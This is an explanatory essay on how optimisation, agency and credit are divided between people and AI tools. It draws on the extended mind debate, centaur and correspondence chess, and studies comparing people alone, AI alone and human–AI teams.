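If the engineer has the password but a machine composes the million-bit message, nothing happens without her. Yet an onlooker could learn almost nothing about her goals from the result. By Wentworth's count, the influence belongs to whoever's goal shaped the message. If she can tell the machine only three bits about what she wants, the outcome can reflect at most three bits of her goal, however capable the machine is.

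That is consistent with the bracket scoring 20 bits on her ordering after she made a choice worth only three, because the program already had her ordering. She might have supplied it earlier, or the program's makers might have guessed most of it, since nobody wants a bracket that breaks. A machine that already has a person's preferences can produce results she ranks highly with very little further instruction.

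### Flint's refusal to divide

Every count so far has assumed that the optimiser can be separated from what it optimises. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint avoids this assumption by considering whole systems, such as the sealed-in builders and their house. Such a system can start from a range of states, which he calls its basin of attraction, and tends to end up in a smaller range, which he calls its target set. Another of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next few steps correct the error and the final answer is the same.

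Optimisation in this sense comes in degrees. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, but a low barrier will stop it. A robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom can move it past the barrier. The system with the robot can withstand more kinds of disturbance, so Flint counts it as a stronger optimising system. But it is also vulnerable to small changes in the robot's code, which can disable the robot or make it send the ball to the top.

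The robot and the ball are easy to tell apart, but Flint thinks that some systems, like his tree, don't divide into an optimiser and the thing it optimises. He discusses an example from the researcher Daniel Filan, in which a person trying to make money would make none without a working liver, but it seems absurd to call the liver an optimiser of income. Flint compares asking whether the liver does the optimising to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. He would ask only whether the whole system is an optimising system. By that standard, the engineer, the program and the files of designs make up one such system, because if someone deletes the shortlist overnight, she runs the program again in the morning. Flint's definition doesn't divide the optimising between her and the program.

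Critics objected that the result depends on how an observer describes the system. Anyone can add dummy variables that reset to zero at every step. This makes the basin of attraction as large as you like while the target set stays the same size, so even a trivial system looks like a powerful optimiser. Flint had said that a satellite isn't an optimising system, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. One critic replied that a satellite gradually loses height to atmospheric drag, and so tends quite reliably to fall to the ground. With thrusters that correct its orbit, it tends to stay in that orbit despite the drag, which is now the disturbance.

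The engineer's role is ambiguous in the same way. When she overrules the program, she disturbs the system if the target is the program's top-ranked design, but if the target is the bracket she wants, her overruling is one way the system reaches it.

Another critic pointed to solvers that find the answer in one go. For a simple curve, algebra can locate the lowest point directly, without successively better estimates or any recovery from a slip in the working. A program that scores every bracket once and sorts the list is much like this. Flint answered that solvers in practical use are nearly always iterative. He conceded that his definition leaves out some things people normally call optimisation, but said he was interested in processes that keep driving the world towards a target despite disturbances.

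Another problem is that any result can look like a target after the event. *Defining optimization* doesn't regard this as a serious threat, but expects a good definition to deal with it. The framework in the *draft introduction to optimization* has the same problem, because someone can always choose an ordering that the system happened to move up. The draft treats optimisation as weaker than agency, so a ball rolling into a basin counts, and agents are one type of optimiser.

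### Looking for an agent

Agents may be easier to single out, because they act for the sake of a result. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a causal test, by which an agent is a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock just the right size to block a pipe stops the water very well, but it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to make a profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

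Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time and going left 30 per cent, so the mouse goes right. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will go left. If the cheese is usually on the right but the ice becomes so bad that the mouse usually slips the wrong way, it should also go left.

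Further experiments separate the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a means. Changing one thing at a time and observing what responds reveals which variables are decisions and which are objectives. Kenton and colleagues prove that this method gives the right answer under several assumptions. The strongest is that every agent knows about each change and responds optimally, which real people often fail to do.

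Whether a machine is an agent can depend on whether its makers count as part of the system. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process adapts when the effects of actions change, but the finished policy is frozen and generally doesn't.

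Other researchers look for agents by testing predictions. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau and colleagues propose that an observer can describe any physical system either as an agent, which pursues goals, or as a device, which responds mechanically to inputs. They find the goal that best fits what the system did, allowing for an occasional random action, and the rule from inputs to outputs that fits best. They then compare how likely the behaviour is under each description. Yudkowsky had suggested a similar test, in which assuming a mind makes a theory more complicated and is justified only if it improves the predictions enough to make up for this. If a coin always lands heads, for example, saying that it wants to do so doesn't improve the prediction.

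Kenton and colleagues object that the comparison in *Agents and Devices* uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it may wrongly classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The comparison also has little evidence to use when there are few options. The engineer's choice of one bracket from eight provides at most three bits of evidence about what her goal was, or whether she had one.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues propose a way to measure the degree to which behaviour is goal-directed. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that something has goals if assuming so is a good way to predict it. Given a possible goal, they model how something with that goal would behave if it were otherwise as random as possible. The better this model predicts the actual behaviour, the more goal-directed the behaviour is. They also extend the measure to systems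 whose goal is unknown. Two later papers, *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), question whether how goal-directed something is can be independent of the observer.

### Who optimised the bracket?

Suppose the program works from the engineer's own ordering and the final bracket scores 20 bits on that ordering. One way to assign credit is to remove a part of the system and see how much worse the result gets. Without the program, she might look at eight random designs and keep the best, which would score only three or four bits. If the program stays but her final choice is replaced by a random pick from the shortlist, the result still scores about 18 bits, so on these figures the program did nearly all the optimising.

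But without the engineer's ordering, the program would have had nothing to rank by. A design picked at random from the whole field scores about one and a half bits on average, so removing her lowers the score even more than removing the program does. Cutting off the electricity would lower it about as much. As with the liver, removing a part shows only that the result depended on it, and the result depended on many other things too.

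Retargeting gives a different answer. Someone can make the system choose a different kind of bracket just as competently by editing the ordering in the program's memory. The engineer can do the same by changing her mind before she writes the ordering. If she changes her mind after the shortlist arrives, she can only choose among eight designs that suited her old aim. This suggests that credit should go to the ordering and whoever controls it, which is a better answer to "Whose goals does the result serve?" than to "What did the selecting?"

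A system can also be retargeted through parts where nobody would look for a goal. Holding something warm against a thermostat's sensor makes the room colder, just as turning down the dial does. An error in the program's calculation of strength could also redirect the search. Kenton and colleagues raise this problem for Flint's proposal, since interfering with almost any variable in a system changes the likely outcome.

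For the causal test, suppose the load on the bracket will now come from the side instead of from above, and both the engineer and the program have this information. The engineer will want a different bracket, so she is an agent. Whether the program is one depends on how it ranks the designs. If she wrote her ordering as a fixed formula that rewards thick vertical ribs, the program will list the same eight brackets until she rewrites the formula. If it simulates each design under the new load, the shortlist will change without her help. The AI model that redesigned the stent was closer to the second program. It read the results of its simulations before deciding what to try next, so it would probably have tried other shapes if the metal had responded differently.

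With the fixed formula, the tests disagree. The system loses about 16 bits without the program and about two without the engineer's final choice, so the removal test favours the program. The retargeting test points to the formula in the program's memory. The causal test picks out the engineer, because only she would respond to the new load. Even she would fail it if she always clicked the first bracket in the list, whatever the load.

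A program that does respond to the load creates a different difficulty, because the method in *Discovering Agents* groups decisions by their objectives. If the program's shortlist and the engineer's choice both respond to the same variable, such as the weight the bracket can bear, the method counts them as one agent's decisions. If the program selects for low cost and she selects for strength, it counts two agents. Kenton and colleagues assume that decisions with a common objective belong to one agent and that wholly unconnected decisions belong to different ones. They call this a simplifying assumption, because no experiment could show whether unconnected decisions came from one agent or two. The same rule would count the engineer alone as two agents if she chose brackets for their strength and her lunch for its taste.

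## When does a computer count as part of someone's mind?

It may be a mistake to treat the engineer and her program as two separate things, as this report has so far, and ask which deserves the credit for the bracket. When a woman works out a chess move in her head, nobody asks whether she or her memory found it, because her memory is part of her. If a computer could be part of a person in the same sense, we would not have to choose between crediting the person and crediting the machine.

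According to the extended mind thesis, things outside the skull can be literal parts of a person's mind. In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) introduce the thesis with the video game Tetris, in which falling shapes have to fit into gaps. A player takes about a second to turn a shape in imagination, but only about three-tenths of a second to turn it on the screen by pressing a button. There is good evidence that players often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns images as fast as the button does. If the implant's work counts as part of her thinking, they see no reason to exclude the button's, since the main remaining difference is that one happens inside the skull and the other outside. This reasoning is known as the parity principle: if something in the world does a job that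 we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers also argue that beliefs can lie outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also had the belief before he opened the notebook, because the entry did for him what a memory did for Inga.

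Nobody explains Inga's behaviour with an extra step about her memory. If Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, every explanation of what he does would need an extra step about the notebook. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a twin of Otto, identical from the skin inwards, who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake and so walks there. On their view, the two men have different beliefs even though their brains are identical.

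They don't claim that consciousness spreads into the notebook, and accept that experiences may depend on the brain alone. Nor would every notebook qualify. They pick out four features of Otto's case:

- he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant
- he can get at the information easily
- he automatically endorses what he finds there
- he consciously endorsed it in the past, which is why it is there.

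Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a person must have consciously endorsed the information in the past, since people may be able to acquire beliefs without noticing. The other features come in degrees, so some cases have no definite answer. Otto's notebook can count as part of his mind even though he can't read it in the shower, just as Inga's memory is part of hers even though she can't consult it when she is asleep.

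### Coupled to a mind, or part of one?

Otto would be less competent without his notebook, just as he would be if he lost part of his brain. Clark and Chalmers take this as support for their view that the notebook is part of his mind, but the engineer would also do worse without her liver or the electricity supply.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, the philosophers Adams and Aizawa make a similar point with a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? "Because it was coupled to the mathematician." They accuse Clark and others of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that an object is part of a mind because it interacts closely with that mind. Motor nerves interact closely with muscles and make them contract, but they aren't part of the muscles.

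Adams and Aizawa think that whether something is part of a mind depends on its own nature. They propose that thinking must involve underived content, which is meaning that doesn't depend on convention. The words in Otto's notebook refer to a street because people use them that way, just as a white flag means surrender. But people couldn't decide by agreement what the firing of a group of neurons means.

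In his reply, *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark tells the same joke about a single cell in a monkey's visual system. Why did the cell think there was a spiral pattern? Because it was coupled to the monkey. The cell doesn't think, but it is part of an animal that does. The notebook doesn't have to think either, and the conditions of availability and trust are meant to determine whether it belongs to a larger system that thinks. Clark adds that even if only the right kind of object could join a mind, some sort of coupling would still have to determine whose mind it joined.

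This deals with the pencil example, though it doesn't show that availability and trust are the right conditions. Adams and Aizawa's own criterion also has a gap, because it doesn't exclude Otto's notebook by itself. They concede that a mental state need not consist entirely of underived content, and Otto's brain supplies plenty of it when he reads the page. To exclude the notebook, they rely on evidence that brains process information differently from tools. Among other things, they pointed out that a brain can process language, recognise faces and drive a car, while the consumer electronics of the time could not. Computers now do all three, so these abilities are no longer evidence of a difference in processing, though there may still be one.

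The philosopher Robert Rupert accepts much of what Clark and Chalmers say about tools but rejects their conclusion. In *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, Rupert (2004) holds that a mind is embedded in its surroundings, which means it depends on them heavily, and in surprising ways, without including them. Suppose a man wants to speak to his friend, who is the only other living thing in the room. He doesn't need a detailed mental picture of the room, because a quick look for signs of life will find her. The room makes his task easier, but it isn't part of his mind. Similarly, Rupert argues, you need to know about the German economy in the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

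Rupert argues from conservatism that if the embedded view explains the same facts, scientists should prefer it because it requires less change to what they already think. Clark and Chalmers also appeal to simplicity, but they mean fewer steps in explaining one of Otto's walks, not fewer revisions to cognitive science. Watching Otto won't show which view is right, since he walks to 53rd Street on both.

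Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, describes the difficulty with the parity principle as a choice between bloat and deadlock. If "doing the same job as memory" means only storing facts and supplying them when needed, a telephone directory may qualify. If it means working as human memory does in detail, even Otto's notebook fails, because Inga's memories strengthen with use and his notes don't. Nobody has shown how detailed the comparison should be, so some later supporters of the thesis gave up parity. This "second wave", as *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains, holds that a tool can extend a mind by doing what the brain does badly or not at all. This view suits computers better, since no brain could have screened 32 million battery materials, but it makes it harder to say which useful things stay outside the mind.

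### A notebook, a search engine and a conversational AI

Clark and Chalmers took the four conditions from Otto's notebook, so it meets them all. In 1998 they expected the Internet to fail several of them unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Smartphones have since put a search engine within reach for most of the day, so availability is no longer much of an obstacle.

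Endorsement is still an obstacle to counting a search engine as part of its user's mind. A search returns pages by strangers, some of whom disagree, and a careful user compares them before she believes anything. She usually has not seen them before, so she can't have endorsed them in the past. But if she searches for a page that she read and trusted last year and never memorised, she is using the search engine much as Otto uses his notebook.

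A conversational AI usually gives a single answer, which is easier to accept without checking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that language models make mistakes, so a sensible user doesn't automatically endorse their answers. She therefore fails one of the conditions for an extended mind and merely consults the model. Awkwardly, a careless user who believes every answer does meet the conditions. The paper prefers to call such systems "AI extenders", a term from earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold that doesn't require automatic endorsement.

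The model almost completely fails the past-endorsement condition, because it composes its answer on the spot. But Clark and Chalmers meant that condition for stored beliefs. Inga's own reasoning leads to conclusions she has never endorsed, and she doesn't accept all her hunches. A model that works through a problem is more like the Tetris button than the notebook, so the parity principle may be a fairer test, and people would call the same steps thinking if Inga went through them in her head.

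A colleague's reasoning also passes this test, but few people would say that a colleague's brain is part of Inga's mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that it could be, given enough trust, reliance and access, and they mention secretaries as well as collaborators. On their view, the 15.6 bits from Ashby's secretary might count as Ashby's own.

Clark treats generative AI as continuous with the past. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he writes that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that recognising this should change how people think about AI's threats and promises. He also recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", which *Doom Researching* (2026) describes as critical practices for ensuring that delegated thinking adds to a person's own thinking and doesn't degrade it.

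Such hygiene is hard to combine with automatic endorsement. Otto only had to be careful when he decided what to write down, and could trust the notebook from then on. A conversational AI gives a new answer each time, so its user has to be careful every time they consult it. Otto's notebook also stays as he left it, while the company that runs the AI can replace the model overnight.

Clark has also helped investigate whether a machine can be extended by a notebook of its own. For *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built Digital Andy, a language model connected to a store of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words. When someone asks a question, software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and gives them to the model along with the question. The model relies partly on this store to answer as Clark would. Even so, they conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended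 AI, so relying on an outside store can't be enough by itself to make an AI extended.

### Between intending and finding

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, think that generative AI needs its own category. They imagine someone at a conference who says that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too … and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and she uses it to express the opinion she already held. They call such cases "midtended" because they fall between what a person intends from within and what she draws from her surroundings. They define midtention as occurring when a generative system's contributions become a constitutive part of how a person intentionally makes something, and she keeps some sense of authorship over the result.

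They object that the conditions of trust and availability assume a passive environment. A potter discovers a pot's form partly by handling the clay, but the clay has no plan. Generative AI is like clay that shapes itself by anticipating her hands, drawing on the history of pottery and on everything she has made before. Ease of use is then a poor guide to who is acting. A smart racket that corrects a player's stroke may feel like part of her arm, even though the racket does some of the aiming.

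Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo classify cases by depth and width. Depth is how finely the human and machine contributions mix, which can be at the level of finished works, sentences, words, movements or even brain signals. Width is how much context the machine uses, from the last word typed to everything the user has ever written and read. Accepting suggestions word by word while writing is midtended, but asking for a picture and receiving it whole is only a conversation. The engineer who receives eight finished designs is therefore at the conversational end. GPT-6 Astra's work on the stent was even further from midtention, because nobody intervened.

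The word "constitutive" in the definition assumes an answer to Adams and Aizawa's question about when a contribution becomes part of the thinking. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo answer that the person has to adopt it as part of what she is trying to make. But they admit that people adopt suggestions for many reasons. She may adopt one because it is what she would have said with more time, because she is lazy, or because she is afraid that her own work is worse.

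Adoption can mislead. Suppose a diner is hesitating over the wine when her smart glasses suggest "Txakoli Generative". The glasses have a record of her tastes and a view of the menu, and she might well have chosen that wine herself, so she may feel that the choice was entirely hers. But two others on the list would have suited her equally well, and the producer of this one had paid for promotion. Her tastes narrowed the list to three wines, and the payment determined which of them the glasses suggested, a selection of about 1.6 bits. A score based on her preferences would show no loss, because she likes the three equally.

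### Control in both directions

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *Position* that an AI should become part of a person's mind through "cognitive co-regulation", in which each constrains the other. The mutual veto in Ashby's coupled systems is a simple version of this. The person would set goals and make value judgments, while the AI would find patterns and explore alternatives. The AI would also show its sources and uncertainty, and prompt her to check when the stakes were high. They contrast this with an "oracle" that searches, filters and summarises in one step, which can make a user feel she understands an answer she cannot audit.

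Otto's notebook doesn't regulate him in this way. Gutoreva and colleagues treat such tools as an earlier form of extension, and reserve the term "co-regulation" for systems that respond to their users. They suggest measuring the coupling by how much information the AI's decisions carry about the person's decisions, or by how often the person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions. Neither measure alone would establish co-regulation, because someone who copies every suggestion scores highest on shared information, and someone who ignores the AI can score high on disagreement. They acknowledge that the framework is still untested.

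*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) sets similar requirements: the person and the AI must adapt to each other, the AI must do the same job as the mental function in question, and the two must causally affect each other. If a system meets these requirements, critics have to either reject functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the job it does, or name something testable that the system still lacks. Adams and Aizawa would presumably name underived content, but they offer no practical test for it.

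In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) map different kinds of thinking system, from slime moulds to people with AI, rather than looking for a boundary. They place human–AI pairs according to how complex the AI is, how richly the two exchange information and how much control the human keeps. A robot vacuum cleaner is an instrument, while a language model can be a collaborator. In an integrated pair, both partners share in perception and decision-making. Integrated pairs differ mainly in whether the human can still monitor and correct the whole system. If she can't, the pair becomes what they call a "humanbot", in which feedback amplifies errors, dependence or delusions. The human in a humanbot may consult the AI constantly and believe it automatically, and so meet Clark and Chalmers's main conditions for counting it as part of her mind better than almost anyone else.

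Solé and colleagues also give a formal definition of agency. Let V measure how far a system is from breaking down, for example by starving, and let π be its policy. J is the total V that the system can expect over a period T, and agency is how sensitive J is to the policy:

J(π) = expected value of ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> V dt

agency = |∂J/∂π|

An animal forages with probability p and otherwise stays in its burrow. If J is 10 when it forages and 2 when it stays, then J = 10p + 2(1 − p), which has a slope of 8, so the animal's agency is 8. A program that its owners can always restore from a backup has the same J whatever it does, so its agency is zero.

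This definition identifies systems whose survival depends on their choices, and these need not be the systems doing the optimising. GPT-6 Astra would score zero for its work on the stent, because the choice of shape did not affect its survival. The engineers would score about zero too, since a bad design would not have killed them. The definition counts only one objective, staying in existence, whereas the causal test that Kenton and colleagues proposed allows any objective.

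### Whose goals does an extended mind have?

If Clark and Chalmers are right and the engineer's program is part of her mind, then its shortlisting was part of her thinking, and she chose the bracket in the same sense as she chooses a restaurant from memory. Deleting the program might also wrong her as an injury would. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers what the thesis would mean for a right against interference with the mind. Some protection might be due even if the thesis is false. According to *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026), anyone who disrupts the environment a person reasons in owes a justification in proportion to the damage, even if the AI is only scaffolding.

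Even if we knew where the engineer's mind ends, we wouldn't know which part of it sets the goals. Anyone who could edit how the program ranks its options could still change what the search aims for. Clark and Chalmers allow that goals may lie outside the brain. They suggest that a waiter who remembers your favourite meals might hold some of your desires as well as your beliefs. By the same reasoning, a file that records what the engineer wants in a bracket could be part of her desires.

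If she edits the file, she has changed her mind. The company that runs the program might instead edit it without telling her. If past endorsement is necessary, the new entries are not her desires, however readily she acts on them. If it isn't, the company has changed what she wants. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether past endorsement is necessary. They raise the same problem when they ask whether Otto believes what somebody else has written in his notebook, and they give no definite answer.

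## Does the human still add anything to the team?

Whether or not the engineer's program is part of her mind, we can remove either one and see how the other performs. A full removal test compares the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. If the pair does better than the person alone, the machine has helped her. She has added something only if the pair does better than the machine alone, but many experiments never run the machine by itself.

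### Chess after Deep Blue

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to Deep Blue in May 1997. He later proposed Advanced Chess, in which each player consults a computer but still chooses the moves. In the first match, in León, Spain, in June 1998, he drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov. Kasparov recalls in his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. He thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

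Freestyle tournaments went further by letting players use any help. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one in June 2005. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, and they ran four chess programs on three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a Russian grandmaster, who had a strong colleague and computers, by 2½ to 1½. Some of their opponents had ratings about 1,000 points higher. By the standard rating formula, a player rated that far below an opponent can expect to score about three points in a thousand games. Many people suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping. He denied it and said it wouldn't matter under freestyle rules, because only the moves they played counted.

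The amateurs also finished ahead of Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine. Nobody entered their three computers without them, as a strict removal test would require. But Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, count eight freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008 and report that human–machine teams like theirs, known as centaurs, consistently took first place. Chess programs could already beat the best humans by then.

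The humans' contribution doesn't seem to have been skill at chess. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same people's results in ordinary chess, centaur chess and engine chess, in which programs play by themselves. Skill at ordinary chess stopped helping once engines were involved. Some people were consistently better than others at working with engines, but this ability was unrelated, or even negatively related, to their chess skill. These differences persisted in engine chess because people still selected and tuned the programs.

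The advantage of having a person choose the moves faded as the engines improved. In 2017, the engine Zor won a freestyle event, the Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third.

Humans kept contributing for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the international federation lets them use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to beat opponents who also had engines. In one game he reached a position in which a well-known opening book recommended castling. The engines of the time also recommended it, because it kept White a pawn ahead. Edwards realised that castling led to an endgame that Black could always draw by blocking the dark squares. He moved a rook instead and won the resulting endgame. The engines could not calculate far enough ahead to distinguish the two endgames.

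Engines based on neural networks have since made such wins very rare. According to figures from the CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, players drew 26% of the games in the first world championship final, which began in 1950, 54% in the final that began in 1999, and 93% in the one that began in 2017. Edwards won the second final after that, in which only 17 of the 136 games had a winner. One competitor lost 13 of those 17. Edwards won only two games, one of them because of a clerical error. According to a commenter in the online discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, he won the other because his opponent withdrew. Ten players shared the title in the next final.

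Edwards still tried to outplay the machines. Against Sergey Osipov, his plan depended on forcing a black pawn to advance repeatedly, and he spent 37 moves making it advance once. He believed he could force the next advance too, but it would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules then allow a draw. One commenter in the discussion argued that any plan a superhuman program wouldn't consider must be bad. Another replied that the program couldn't calculate thirty moves ahead, though Edwards needed it to check each step for blunders.

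The draws don't settle the argument. Both players in a correspondence game have an engine, so the results never compare an engine that has human help with one that doesn't. A person might also improve an engine's position slightly in every game without ever turning a draw into a win. Commenters suggested the obvious experiments, such as playing Edwards and his computers against an unmodified engine run by a novice, but none cited a case where anyone had tried one.

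### Knowing which partner to trust

A centaur player has to decide when to overrule the machine. Shoresh and Loewenstein studied that decision separately by building a team entirely out of programs. One member, Maia, had learned to imitate human players at a strong amateur level. The other, Leela, was about equally strong but had learned only by playing against itself. Whenever they chose different moves, a "manager" picked one. Each version of the team played a thousand games against a third program, scoring a point for a win and half a point for a draw.

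| Who chose the move | Share of possible points |
|---|---|
| Leela always | 35% |
| Maia always | 40% |
| A strong chess engine, looking one move ahead | 48% |
| The same engine at its best search depth | 50% |
| A manager trained only on the results of games | 54% |
| An "oracle" that could simulate both partners and the opponent | 80% |

Tossing a coin between the two moves gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so variety alone didn't help. The strong engine did help, but far less than its own ability would suggest. With a deep search, it would have scored 94% playing its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that a "curse of knowledge" limited its help. The engine evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, but Maia and Leela had to play on.

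The trained manager had no chess knowledge at the start. It received only the position, not the two proposed moves, and learned from the results which partner to choose in each position. This fits the finding that good centaur players need not be good chess players. The manager supplies at most one bit for each disagreement, yet the oracle's choices doubled the better partner's score. No real player could match the oracle, because it could test each move against the opponent's actual replies.

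Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with stronger and stronger versions. When the gap between the partners was modest, the trained manager and the strong engine both still improved on Leela alone, but with larger gaps neither did. Even in the most unequal team, the oracle still made large gains while rarely choosing the weaker partner's move. A much weaker partner may therefore sometimes have the better idea but still not help the team, because nobody can tell when that happens.

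### A hundred experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for the same pattern outside chess. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks with different scoring, it used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of scores.

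The teams did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than the better partner working alone, with an effect size of 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If only performance on these tasks had mattered, using the stronger partner alone would usually have been better.

Which partner was stronger made a great deal of difference. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both of them, by 0.46 over the better one. When the AI was better, the team fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for several tasks:

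| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people improved by 14 points with the AI's help, but the AI would have done better alone. If the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have got about 88% right. People in the study often chose wrongly between their own answer and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

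These scores don't directly show how much credit each partner deserves. One standard method, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages what each partner adds when joining first and when joining second. Suppose half the hotel reviews were fake, so guessing would score 50%. The person alone scores five points above that, but adding her to the AI lowers its score by four, so her average contribution is half a point. The AI's average contribution is 18.5 points, and together they account for the 19 points by which the team beat guessing. The method gives the person a little credit even though the AI would have scored higher without her.

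The centaur players do not fit easily with Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation. They were worse at chess than their engines, yet reported knowing when to overrule them. Practice may explain some of the difference. A freestyle player got to know particular programs over many games, whereas the people in an experiment may have had a few dozen examples to learn from.

The kind of task mattered as well. Teams did worse than the better partner by 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, but better by 0.19 on tasks where they made something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the results came from creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work may divide up more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine parts.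 In most of the decision experiments, both partners made the whole decision and the person had the final say. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to each partner in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to mean much.

Designers often show an AI's confidence or an explanation to help people judge its advice, but neither made a significant difference on average. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the analysis excluded tasks that a person or an AI couldn't attempt alone, where a partnership might matter most.

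### Newer models, and a different way of combining

The AI in those experiments is now very old. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial in which fifty doctors were given difficult cases and half of them could consult the language model GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

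A different way of combining doctors and AI did much better. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone. Adding one AI model to a group of people helped, as did adding a person to a group of models. People and AI models made systematically different mistakes, so their errors tended to cancel out.

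The researchers used a formula to combine diagnoses that people and models had made separately. No doctor had to decide whether to believe the machine, the step where doctors in the GPT-4 trial seem to have lost most of the benefit. The doctors still improved the results, but they did so by contributing independent opinions, not by managing the models. Whether people still improve such a group depends on how often they are right when the models are wrong, and better models are wrong less often.

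In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 experienced developers 246 real tasks and randomly allowed or disallowed AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster. The experiment compared developers working alone with developers who could use AI, and the AI systems of early 2025 could not have finished most of the tasks by themselves.

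METR, the evaluation group that ran the experiment, tried to repeat it with later tools. It explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Refusals like these make the removal test hard to run. Here, they probably kept the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time out of the results.

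### The human share of AI research

AI research is a good place to apply the test in 2026, because AI does a growing share of it and it is the self-improving tool-making that Engelbart hoped for. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

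The 88% figure measures how often people were involved, not how much they did. An engineer who redesigns a change and one who only redirects the AI would presumably both count. It also doesn't show how the changes would have turned out without them. Some might have been nearly as good, while others might have failed completely for lack of one correction. By late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. To check either statement, someone would need to know how fast the lab would have moved without AI, and a lab can't easily repeat its work to find out.

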